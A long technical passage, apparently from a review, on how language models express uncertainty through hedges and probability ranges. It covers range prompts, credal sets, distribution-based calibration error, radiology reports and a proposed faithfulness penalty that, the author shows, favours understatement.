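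The trained model then answered other questions with no instruction to hedge. On SimpleQA, its calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, and its AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Telling the untrained model to hedge worked better there, giving a calibration error of 0.72 and an AUROC of 0.66. On NQ-Open, a set of general questions not used in the training, the trained model did much better than the instructed one, with a calibration error of 0.28 against 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.57.

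Training of this kind gives hedges a definition that they lack in ordinary models. The developer decides in advance which amount of disagreement goes with which group of phrases, so the rule for using a phrase is fixed and, at least in principle, public. The cut-offs between the five levels are sharp, so each group stands for an interval of internal agreement, even though the words remain vague to readers. Better calibration doesn't show that the model's hedges follow this rule, because Tao and colleagues scored the model against correct answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

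In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues fine-tune models to use hedges that match their internal confidence. Liu and Cohan note that studies of this kind judge the match by how decisive the wording sounds to people. A model that used hedges consistently but gave them private meanings would score badly by that standard, and it should if its users can rely only on the words' ordinary meanings.

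## Experiments that ask models for ranges instead of single numbers

A model prompted for a single number will give one, even if its uncertainty is too imprecise for one number to represent. Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that let models answer with ranges, using several forms of imprecise probability, and compared them with prompts for single numbers, mostly on question answering.

They divide uncertainty into a part that comes from the question, as when it has several right answers, and a part that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. No amount of knowledge can remove the first part. One example asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England, Wales and the United Kingdom are all defensible answers, so even a model with complete information about the tournament can't determine which one the questioner wants. A model with no information about the tournament might also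 divide its confidence evenly among the three, but its uncertainty would come from ignorance.

### Four prompts

The first prompt still produces single probabilities. It is named after Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted probabilities as fair betting prices. The model assigns each candidate answer a price, the most to pay for a bet that returns a dollar if the answer is right, and the prices must add up to one dollar. Yang and colleagues then compute the entropy of the prices, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0 when the whole dollar is on one answer and highest when the prices are equal. Prices of 45, 45, 5 and 5 cents have an entropy of 1.02, compared with 0.17 for prices of 97, 1, 1 and 1 cents.

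It is safer to read these prices as shares of the model's confidence than as true betting prices. If England, Wales and the United Kingdom are all correct answers, each bet is worth a dollar, but the prompt allows only one dollar in total. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its expected profit, but if the model had to buy every bet at its own price, it would always spend exactly a dollar, and its choice of prices would not change its winnings.

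The range prompt instructs the model to give two probabilities for each answer, the lowest it rates as plausible and the highest it rates as defensible. For the drug question, a model might give 0.6 and 0.85.

Yang and colleagues form a credal set by asking several models, or one model several times, for a single probability per answer and keeping the lowest and highest. For example, five runs that give 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85 produce a range from 0.6 to 0.85, although no run reported a range. The researchers ask how likely an answer is to be given as a response, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to be right.

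Under the possibility prompt, the model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and how plausible it is that the right answer is missing from the list. As with other possibility measures, the scores don't have to add up to 1.

### Consistency checks and the width of a range

A program checks each reply and repeats the request if the numbers are inconsistent. The betting prices must be non-negative and add up to 1. The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1, because otherwise no probability distribution could satisfy them all. For the same reason, the upper probabilities should add up to at least 1, but Yang and colleagues skip that check because their score for a whole question uses only the lower probabilities.

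The score is called *maximum mean imprecision*, and it comes from Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. For a single answer, it is the upper probability minus the lower. For a question with several candidate answers, one takes every possible group of answers, finds the gap between the upper and lower probability that the right answer is in the group, and keeps the largest gap:

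$$\text{MMI} = \max_A \left\{\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\right\} \le 1 - \sum_y \underline{P}(y).$$

The number of groups doubles with each additional answer, so the exact calculation soon becomes slow. Chau and colleagues prove the bound on the right, which takes only one addition per answer.

Suppose a model gives four answers lower probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 unassigned, so the probability of any answer or group of answers can be at most 0.2 above its lower probability. The first answer can have a probability of at most 0.6, and the first two together can have at most 0.9.

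The bound can overstate the imprecision because it ignores the upper probabilities. If the model also gave upper probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest gap for any group would be 0.1, but the score would still be 0.2.

For possibility scores, the measure is the second-highest score divided by the highest, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.67. Possibility scores can't fully separate ambiguity from ignorance, because two fully plausible answers give the maximum of 1 whether the question has two right answers or the model has no idea which is right.

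### A puzzle with known noise

Real questions don't come labelled with how unsure a model should be, so Yang and colleagues built a puzzle in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. It replaces each letter of a word with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, moves the last letter to the front, and then puts each letter in lower case with probability $p$. APPLE becomes NCCYR, then RNCCY, and may appear as RnCCY or rNCcY. GPT-5-mini sees worked examples and has to transform a new word. Any mix of upper and lower case counts as correct. Nobody can predict which letters will be in lower case, but more examples make the rule easier to learn.

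When the researchers raised $p$ from 0 to 0.5 with 80 examples, the uncertainty in the model's ordinary confidence score and in its betting prices rose roughly linearly. The widths from the range prompt and from repeated runs barely changed, and the possibility score rose a little before levelling off.

They then fixed $p$ at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80, with 25 runs for each number. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and stated narrower ranges, but its ordinary confidence score still showed high uncertainty.

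This is the best evidence in the study that the ranges contain information the single numbers don't. If the model had added a fixed margin to its usual number, the ranges wouldn't have narrowed. If their width had depended only on that number, they would have widened as the noise increased. But the result comes from one small model and one puzzle, and shifting letters by 13 places is a well-known cipher that the model had probably seen in training. The widths also can't be taken literally, because with repeated runs they moved only between roughly 0.5 and 0.65, while the error rate moved between roughly 0.5 and 0.1.

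### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on 200 questions from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, mix questions that have one right answer with questions that have several. Each model first listed the candidate answers itself, so the method can't detect an ambiguity that the model overlooks.

The entropy of the betting prices was the best detector of ambiguous questions. In a further check on MAQA, the researchers used a large text corpus to estimate how often each answer goes with each question, then compared pairs of questions to see which was more ambiguous. The betting prices matched the corpus estimates on 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for the entropy of the model's predicted answers, 52 per cent for a method that adds clarifications to the question, and the 50 per cent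 expected from guessing.

Ambiguity therefore affects the single probabilities but is not meant to affect the ranges. The betting prompt also includes an instruction to consider unclear names, events and answer formats. Some of its success may come from that instruction rather than from the bets.

The ranges have a different task, which is to warn of wrong answers. These are the AUROCs on questions with only one right answer:

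| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence score | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Stated range | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Credal set from five runs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Possibility score | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

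The stated range had the best average rank of the ten methods in the study. Its advantage over a single score came almost entirely from Gemini, where it gained four or five points on each dataset. With GPT-5 the difference was never much more than a point, and on AmbigQA the single score did slightly better.

Even Gemini's improvement doesn't show that a range carries more information than a single probability. Suppose a model gives nearly every answer it chooses an upper probability close to 1. The width is then about 1 minus the lower probability, so sorting answers by width is nearly the same as sorting them by the lower probability alone. A better test would compare answers whose ranges have the same midpoint, such as 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.9, to see whether width still predicts errors.

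The widths also agreed well with the distance between the model's answer distribution and the corpus frequencies. Strictly, that distance measures how wrong the model is, though Yang and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for ignorance. A model with a firm but false belief would be far from the corpus frequencies and have no imprecision to report.

### Ranges and the answers models choose

The same ranges can lead to different choices under different decision rules. Suppose a model gives answer A a range of 0.4 to 0.5, B a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and C a range of 0 to 0.4. A cautious rule is to pick the answer with the highest lower probability, which is A, while an optimistic rule is to pick the one with the highest upper probability, which is B.

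Yang and colleagues checked which rule best matched the answers models gave on AmbigQA. They compared both of these rules with two others, one based on the highest single probability and one that averages over different clarifications of the question. The cautious rule matched most often.

The stated ranges therefore fit the models' choices, but this doesn't mean the models used a range to choose. A model that has already settled on an answer may give it the highest lower probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found something similar for single ratings. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, confidence ratings in words separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 on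 two datasets. The ratings predicted the later decision better, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that could be predicted from the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer options. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. If stated ranges work the same way, a high lower probability may mean mainly that the model is ready to stand by an answer. The same method could test this by removing the part of a range that a single confidence score can predict and checking what the rest predicts.

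### Credal sets built without asking the model

Researchers can also derive ranges from a model's output probabilities instead of asking the model to report them. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) trained five LoRA adapters for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained on a different resampling of the same data and with different settings, so disagreements among the five reflect choices that the data don't determine.

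For each answer, the lowest and highest of the five probabilities form a range. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns every answer it can't exclude. If A has a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and B a range of 0.2 to 0.45, it returns only A. The rule is very cautious. Suppose one adapter gives A 0.48 and B 0.45, and another gives A 0.44 and B 0.10. Both adapters give A the higher probability, but A's lower probability of 0.44 is below B's upper probability of 0.45, so the system returns both answers.

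On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. When the answers were grouped by confidence, the ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups. Manchingal and colleagues also tested the system on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. When they replaced the correct passage with a wrong one, the share of questions on which the system committed to an answer fell from 31–48 per cent to 4–8 per cent.

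Much of this benefit comes from having five adapters rather than from using ranges. When Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models, answered only the 80 per cent of questions it was most confident about, measuring confidence with ranges or with the entropy of the adapters' averaged probabilities changed accuracy by at most one point on every dataset. Ranges were clearly better at detecting wrong passages on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma against 0.72 for the best score from the averaged adapters. On Qwen2.5-7B, a score computed from the adapters without ranges did better.

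A narrow range here means only that the adapters agree. They share the same underlying model and can all repeat its mistakes. On 250 requests for harmful content, Gemma's adapters committed to refusals 97 per cent of the time. Safety training had made refusing the obvious way to begin a response, so the agreement had nothing to do with knowledge. The width also depends on the number of adapters, since adding one can widen a range but never narrow it.

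Repeated runs of a single model have the same problem. If the model's reported numbers are normally distributed, the range from 20 runs is about 1.6 times as wide as the range from five. The width of the range also depends on the sampling temperature.

Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, show how much such settings matter. They took 500 story prompts, each with ten stories by people, and had four models write ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling settings, 100,000 in all. They scored each group of ten stories for variety in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. For each model and setting, they plotted every prompt as a point using its three scores, and they call the smallest convex shape around all 500 points the "credal set".

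Those points are scores for variety, not probability distributions, so the shapes are not credal sets in the sense used for hedges and don't give any claim a lower and an upper probability. The best match with the human stories scored 0.434 out of 1. The choice of sampling setting accounted for 39 to 72 per cent of the variation in each model's scores. Garces Arias and colleagues call this share epistemic, which usually means uncertainty from lack of knowledge, but much of it reflects a setting the researchers chose.

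A stated range is therefore the only one of these that could express the model's own imprecise belief. Each adapter or run gives precise probabilities, and the imprecision appears only when a researcher combines them. But a stated range could also come from a learned habit of giving wider margins in unfamiliar situations, which would be useful to a reader and would explain the letter puzzle results equally well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the models' reports are roughly rational and can't fully verify this assumption.

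### The missing test of hedges

None of these experiments shows that a model's "likely" stands for the range the model would give if asked. Several studies have collected some of the data needed to test this. Tao and colleagues used one prompt for a hedged answer and another for a confidence score from 0 to 100, but neither prompt asked for a range. Terranova and colleagues had models give both a hedge and a number on the same questions, but collected ranges only from people. For the 80 English answers in their survey, people interpreted the hedges as ranges whose lower and upper bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.61.

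Other designs set the range for each hedge in advance. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Likely" as 0.6 to 0.7 and "Highly likely" as 0.8 to 0.9, so a model's choice of label can't show how it would otherwise use those words. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for ranges around numerical estimates, which are ranges for an unknown quantity rather than for the probability a hedge expresses.

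The missing experiment would collect both a hedge and a probability range for the same claim. A researcher could ask a model a thousand questions and let it hedge its answers in its own words. The researcher would then remove the hedges and, in a new conversation, ask the model for a lower and an upper probability for each claim. If the hedges were left in, the model could just translate each one into a typical range.

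The researcher would then compare claims whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths, such as 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.9. If the model says "likely" equally often for both, the hedge reflects at most the midpoint, and the user can't learn from it how imprecise the estimate is. If the model uses "likely" for the first and something like "possibly" for the second, its word choice conveys some of the imprecision.

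Cases with known evidence would help to separate imprecision in a model's probability from vagueness in the word "likely". Suppose a large bag contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. In one version, someone has drawn ten balls at random and seven were red. In the other, they have drawn a thousand and 700 were red. "Likely" reasonably describes the chance that the next ball is red in both versions. The model's range should be much wider after ten draws than after a thousand if it reflects the imprecision of the model's probability, but about the same both times if it reflects what the word "likely" covers.

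Researchers could use bets to test whether a model also acts on the range it states. They would offer to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if a claim is true. If the model states a range of 0.6 to 0.85 but consistently buys the ticket instead of declining both offers, it is behaving as if it had a single probability above 0.7.

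## Calibration studies that treat a hedge as a distribution

In the example with 100 drug questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 when the evaluator read "likely" as 0.6 instead of 0.7. Wang and colleagues give each hedge a confidence distribution rather than a single number, and compute the error from the whole distribution.

### Spreading one statement over many bins

The curves come mostly from surveys. For each hedge, the researchers choose the Beta distribution with the same mean $m$ and variance $v$ as the answers. Its parameters are $mk$ and $(1-m)k$, where $k = m(1-m)/v - 1$. For example, answers with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 give Beta(2,2), the paper's example of a curve for "maybe". The density of Beta(2,2) at a probability $s$ is $6s(1-s)$, which peaks at 0.5 and falls to 0 at both ends.

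The ordinary ECE puts each statement into one confidence bin. Here a statement counts partly towards every bin, with a weight equal to the share of its hedge's curve that lies in that bin. Let $w_{nm}$ be the weight of statement $n$ in bin $m$, let $y_n$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and let $c_{nm}$ be the average value of the curve within the bin. With $N$ statements, the three quantities in the ECE become

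$$p_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_{nm}, \qquad r_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}, \qquad g_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,c_{nm}}{\sum_n w_{nm}}.$$

Here $p_m$ is the bin's share of all the weight, $r_m$ is the weighted share of true statements in the bin, and $g_m$ is the bin's weighted average confidence. The error is $\sum_m p_m |r_m - g_m|$, as before. If every curve is a spike at one number, the weights are all 0 or 1 and the result is the ordinary ECE.

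Spreading also gives smoother charts of accuracy against confidence. In Terranova and colleagues' ordinary charts, the lines for German, Hindi and Chinese were jagged and U-shaped, which they attribute to bins with very few answers, while the spread versions had steadier, rising lines. But spreading blends each hedge with its neighbours, so a hedge that a model misuses may no longer stand out.

### A well-calibrated "maybe" with an error of 0.1875

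Suppose a speaker says "maybe" about many events, and half of them happen. If "maybe" means 0.5, the calibration error is 0. With Beta(2,2) and four bins, the calculation runs as follows:

| Bin | Share of the weight | Average confidence | Share true | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.381 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.041 |
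| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.344 | 0.619 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.156 | 0.838 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.053 |

The last column adds up to 0.1875 before rounding. Every bin has the same share of true statements because every statement has the same weights. As the bins become narrower, the sum becomes an integral. Writing $u$ for the distance from 0.5,

$$\int_0^1 |s-0.5|\,6s(1-s)\,ds = 12\int_0^{0.5} u\,(0.25-u^2)\,du = 0.1875.$$

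The number of bins matters little as long as there are several. Wang and colleagues use 100, which puts a bin edge at 0.5 and gives the same figure. Five bins would give 0.173, because the two sides of the middle bin cancel out, and a single bin would give 0.

The result also follows from the paper's definition of calibration. A speaker is calibrated if, among statements with a score of $S$, a share $S$ are true. The ECE is the average distance between the score and the share that are true. A hedge doesn't supply a score, so Wang and colleagues treat the score as a random draw from the hedge's curve. Their proof that the estimates converge on the right values assumes that, for a given case, the draw is independent of whether the statement is true. In the example, half of the events happen regardless of the draw, so the error is the average distance between a draw and 0.5.

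That assumption can be wrong. Suppose two speakers say "maybe" about every event they discuss. The first discusses only fair coin flips. The second has an exact probability in mind for each event, and these probabilities follow a Beta(2,2) distribution. They are also accurate, so events given a probability of 0.3, for example, happen 30 per cent of the time. Half the events happen for each speaker, so the formula gives both an error of 0.1875, even though neither has misjudged any probability.

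### Whether vagueness should count as error

There is a reasonable case for counting it. If the curve is fitted to a survey, it describes readers, and 0.1875 is the average distance between a reader's interpretation of "maybe" and the true frequency. A patient who takes the word to mean 0.2 has been misled, even if another patient errs equally far in the other direction, and "fifty-fifty" would have given both a more accurate estimate.

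But this measures misunderstanding, and calling it calibration error blames the speaker's judgement for differences in how the audience interprets the hedge. On this measure, a speaker who says "exactly 50 per cent" about events that happen 65 per cent of the time has an error of 0.15, and so appears better calibrated than the speaker whose "maybe" is right on average.

The amount that vagueness adds also depends on how wrong the speaker is:

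| Share of "maybe" events that happen | Error with "maybe" as 0.5 | Error with "maybe" as Beta(2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Vagueness adds the most to the measured calibration error when the speaker is right on average, and adds nothing when the events always happen. The formula therefore makes well-calibrated and poorly calibrated speakers look more alike than they are.

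With two hedges, it can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a radiologist calls half of all findings "likely" and the other half "unlikely". For simplicity, give "likely" the density $2s$, with a mean of 2/3, and "unlikely" the density $2(1-s)$, with a mean of 1/3. If two thirds of the "likely" findings and one third of the "unlikely" ones are present, the frequency for each word matches its mean. Using the means gives an error of 0, while the distribution formula gives 0.167.

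Now suppose that every "likely" finding is real and none of the "unlikely" ones are. This radiologist is far too cautious, and using the means gives an error of 1/3. The distribution formula gives exactly 0, because at any score $s$, a share $s$ of the weight comes from "likely" findings, all of which are real, so the frequency matches the score. An evaluator who relied on this formula would tell the first radiologist to improve, but not the second.

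Calibration studies would be clearer if they reported two figures for each hedge. One is the gap between the mean of its distribution and how often claims made with it turn out true, which concerns the speaker's use of the word. The other is the distribution's spread, which reflects how much readers' interpretations vary.

### What the formula shows about radiologists

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, from scans taken at most 12 hours apart. They treated the hedges in the X-ray report as predictions and the CT report as the truth, since CT shows more detail. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, extracted each finding and its hedge. On about 150 hand-labelled examples, it was right 97 per cent of the time for X-ray reports and 91 per cent for CT reports. The curves came from the survey of 142 radiologists.

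CT reports contain hedges too. The researchers count a hedged CT finding as partly true, using the share of the area under its curve that lies above 0.5. On a conference poster, Wang and colleagues use Beta(4,1) as an example of a curve for "likely". Its mean is 0.8, but 94 per cent of its area lies above 0.5, so a "likely" on the CT report would count as 0.94 of a true finding. If such findings are present 80 per cent of the time, this overstates how often the X-ray report was right.

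The radiologists differed in their favourite hedges and in their calibration. As a group they tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. They also seemed underconfident when they used weak hedges such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Wang and colleagues link this last pattern to older research on how people misjudge probabilities.

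The formula can produce the same pattern by itself. The radiologist whose "likely" and "unlikely" findings are present two thirds and one third of the time uses both words correctly. But at a score of $s$, the formula gives a frequency of $(1+s)/3$, which is 0.4 at a score of 0.2 and 0.6 at a score of 0.8, so on a chart this radiologist looks underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end. The line is flattened because spreading mixes statements with different hedges at each score. Some of the real radiologists' apparent bias may have the same cause. A simple check would be to compare how often "possibly" findings were present with the mean of the curve for "possibly", and to do the same for every other hedge.

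### Advice to replace some hedges

Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 can correct overconfidence in numerical forecasts. Shifting a hedge's curve slightly is less useful, because there may be no word that fits the new curve. Wang and colleagues instead look for better ways to use the existing words. They treat this as an optimal transport problem, from the branch of mathematics about moving quantities from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

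They first compute what would happen to the error if the speaker replaced one hedge with another throughout. If hedge $k$ makes up a share $a_k$ of all statements, the cost per use of replacing it with hedge $l$ is

$$C_{kl} = \frac{\text{ECE}(k \to l) - \text{ECE}}{a_k}.$$

A negative cost means that the replacement helps. A program then finds the values of $T_{kl}$, the share of all statements that should move from $k$ to $l$, that minimise the total of $C_{kl}T_{kl}$. Suppose "likely" makes up 40 per cent of a speaker's statements, and the plan moves 12 per cent of all statements from "likely" to "maybe". The advice is then to replace 30 per cent (0.12/0.40) of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

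Minimising error alone rarely leads to replacing a hedge only some of the time. If a radiologist says "likely" every time and is right 60 per cent of the time, the distribution formula gives an error of 0.231 with Beta(4,1). Switching entirely to "maybe", with Beta(2,2), gives 0.202. Each replacement lowers the error by the same amount, so the plan with the lowest error replaces them all. Partial replacement comes from an extra term that discourages large changes in how often the speaker uses each hedge, and from another setting that controls how much the plan splits one hedge among several. A partial replacement figure such as 30 per cent therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as the speaker's record.

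The plan also uses only the hedge, so the 30 per cent of statements it replaces are chosen at random. Suppose 60 out of 100 "likely" findings are real. Replacing 30 at random removes about 18 real ones and leaves 70, of which about 42, still 60 per cent, are real. A radiologist could do better by replacing the 30 weakest cases. If only 12 of those were real, 48 of the remaining 70 would be, or 69 per cent. The advice may therefore work better as a prompt to reconsider than as an automatic rule.

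For edema, a build-up of fluid, the program recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, the recommended "may" replaces "absent" in the paper's text but "present" in a caption. Only the version in the text would correct underconfidence. Wang and colleagues report improvements in the Brier score and in a version of the calibration error that excludes fully certain statements. They also warn that turning every "present" into "maybe" would make the reports much less informative.

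### Results for language models

For language models, they used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models, all from 2024, had to choose one of 12 hedges for each answer. GPT-4o had supplied both the hedges and their curves. The researchers learned the replacement plan on half of the questions and tested it on the rest:

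| Model | SciQ error before | SciQ error after | TruthfulQA error before | TruthfulQA error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

These figures use only the mean of each curve so the researchers could compare the plan with older methods for adjusting numbers. Those methods did about as well, but they produce numbers rather than hedges.

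The large gains are on TruthfulQA, where the models were right only about a third of the time, and most of those gains could come from lowering confidence on every question. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy would bring the ECE to 0. GPT-4o was right on 35 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, so a constant forecast of 0.35 would have a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Its recalibrated hedges scored 0.21, which makes them slightly more informative to users than the overall accuracy would have been.

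Another comparison used the full curves. GPT-4o's error on SciQ was 0.20 with hedges and curves from a survey of 123 people, and 0.11 with hedges and curves that GPT-4o had supplied. Claude and Gemini improved by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues conclude that it works better to let a model propose hedges and use its own interpretation of them. But the two conditions differ in both the words and the curves, and the spread of a curve alone can change the error. More importantly, people who read "likely" don't have GPT-4o's curve for it. If they interpret the word as the survey's respondents do, the higher error is the relevant one.

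Terranova and colleagues applied the formula to 23 versions of open models. For each hedged answer, they fitted a Beta curve with as much of its area as possible inside the range that each respondent to their survey had given. The fitted curve can be much narrower than each person's range. For example, if one person answers 0.5 to 0.8 and another 0.6 to 0.9, any curve that lies entirely between 0.6 and 0.8 fits perfectly, even a very narrow one.

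On multiple-choice questions, the models' hedges were better calibrated than the percentages they stated, but worse than the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. On open questions, the hedges had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer. These two errors aren't quite comparable, because the formula counts spread only for the hedges. Both are large mainly because the models were right only about a quarter of the time.

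### Rewriting whole statements

A sentence such as "I think it's probably Lima, but I could be wrong" contains several hedges, and a curve for "probably" alone doesn't capture their combined effect. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution to model how sure the speaker of the whole statement seems to different readers. The mean is the average reader's impression. The concentration, which is the sum of the distribution's two parameters, is higher when readers agree more closely.

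Their system first recalibrates the mean. It uses Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a smooth curve to a record of right and wrong answers:

$$m' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $m$ is the old mean, $m'$ is the new one, and the system learns $w$ and $b$ from 30 per cent of the questions. Yeh and colleagues keep the concentration the same because right and wrong answers don't show how closely readers should agree. For example, if the readings of an answer follow Beta(8,2) and the new mean is 0.6, the target becomes Beta(6,4).

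Next, the system looks for hedges that fit the target. Its dictionary gives a Beta curve for each hedge, based on up to 180 ratings of sentences such as "It rains tomorrow" with the hedge added. The system picks the 30 hedges whose means are nearest the target's, then narrows these to the five whose whole curves are closest to it. A language model receives these five and rewrites the answer to match.

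The readers in this study were three small language models, each rating every statement three times. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with those Tao and colleagues had collected from people. That is good agreement on how confident a statement sounds, but the test isn't fully independent because the models' instructions included human ratings of hedges from the same source. The correlation also doesn't show that the three models disagree with one another about the same sentences as people do, and the concentration depends on that disagreement.

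Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, on SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, and on TruthfulQA. The original answers came from a prompt that asked for short, direct replies. The system could take its starting distribution from the wording of an answer, from the model's word probabilities, or from agreement among 20 sampled answers. These are averages over the five models:

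| Result | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in distribution-based ECE, starting from agreement among answers | 50% | 59% | 45% |
| Fall in distribution-based ECE, starting from wording | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| AUROC of the original wording | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC after rewriting from agreement | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| AUROC after rewriting from wording | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

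The system improved calibration substantially, and much more than telling the models to hedge did. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.25 with the system and to 0.39 with the instruction.

But better calibration didn't always make the hedges more informative. On SQuAD 2.0, rewriting answers based only on their original wording cut the calibration error by 43 per cent, while the AUROC stayed at chance level. The original answers conveyed an average confidence of 0.84 but were right 56 per cent of the time, so making all of them sound less sure was enough to reduce the error. The rewritten hedges helped readers pick out wrong answers only when the system used information that the original wording lacked, such as disagreement among the 20 samples.

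Using that disagreement also mixes two kinds of spread. If 16 of the 20 answers agree, the system starts from Beta(16,4), whose concentration is 20 because there were 20 samples. It then searches for hedges on which readers agree to a similar degree, although the number of samples has nothing to do with how readers interpret words. It therefore makes sense to match the mean of the two distributions but not their width.

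### A penalty that favours understatement

Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single answers, which they call *faithfulness divergence*. It measures how much readers would have to change their minds on learning whether an answer was right. The readers' distribution, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), becomes Beta($\alpha+1$, $\beta$) if the answer is right and Beta($\alpha$, $\beta+1$) if it is wrong. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, multiplied by the concentration:

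$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\,\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}).$$

The multiplication is meant to make a confident error count for more than a tentative one. Yeh and colleagues tested this on groups of answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Wrong answers that sounded confident to all the judges had an average score of 2.93, while wrong answers on which the judges disagreed widely scored 0.49. The score therefore helps find errors that a model states confidently. But right answers that sounded unsure scored 0.55, more than the wrong answers that divided the judges, even though those wrong answers conveyed an average confidence of 0.66. The expected Brier score ranks these two groups in the opposite order.

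When readers agree closely, the score has a simple form. Their readings then have a variance of about $m(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $m$ is the mean. Learning that the answer is right multiplies the density at each probability $p$ by $p/m$, and for readings close to $m$ the divergence is about the variance divided by $2m^2$. Multiplying by the concentration gives the first of these limits, and the same steps with $1-m$ in place of $m$ give the second:

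$$\text{FD} \to \frac{1-m}{2m} \ \text{if right}, \qquad \text{FD} \to \frac{m}{2(1-m)} \ \text{if wrong}.$$

Suppose a speaker believes a claim with probability 0.8 and words it so that readers take away 0.8. The penalty is 0.125 if the claim is true and 2 if it is false, so the speaker expects 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. If the speaker conveys 2/3 instead, the penalties are 0.25 and 1, and the expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. Understatement pays at other levels of belief as well:

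| Speaker's belief | Expected penalty for conveying it | Mean with the lowest expected penalty | Expected penalty there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The result doesn't require perfect agreement among readers. With a concentration of 30, a speaker who believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.49 for conveying 0.8 through Beta(24,6) and a lower one, 0.39, for conveying 2/3 through Beta(20,10). A Brier score for the mean reading would favour honesty, because the speaker's expected penalty would be 0.16 for conveying 0.8 and 0.178 for conveying 2/3.

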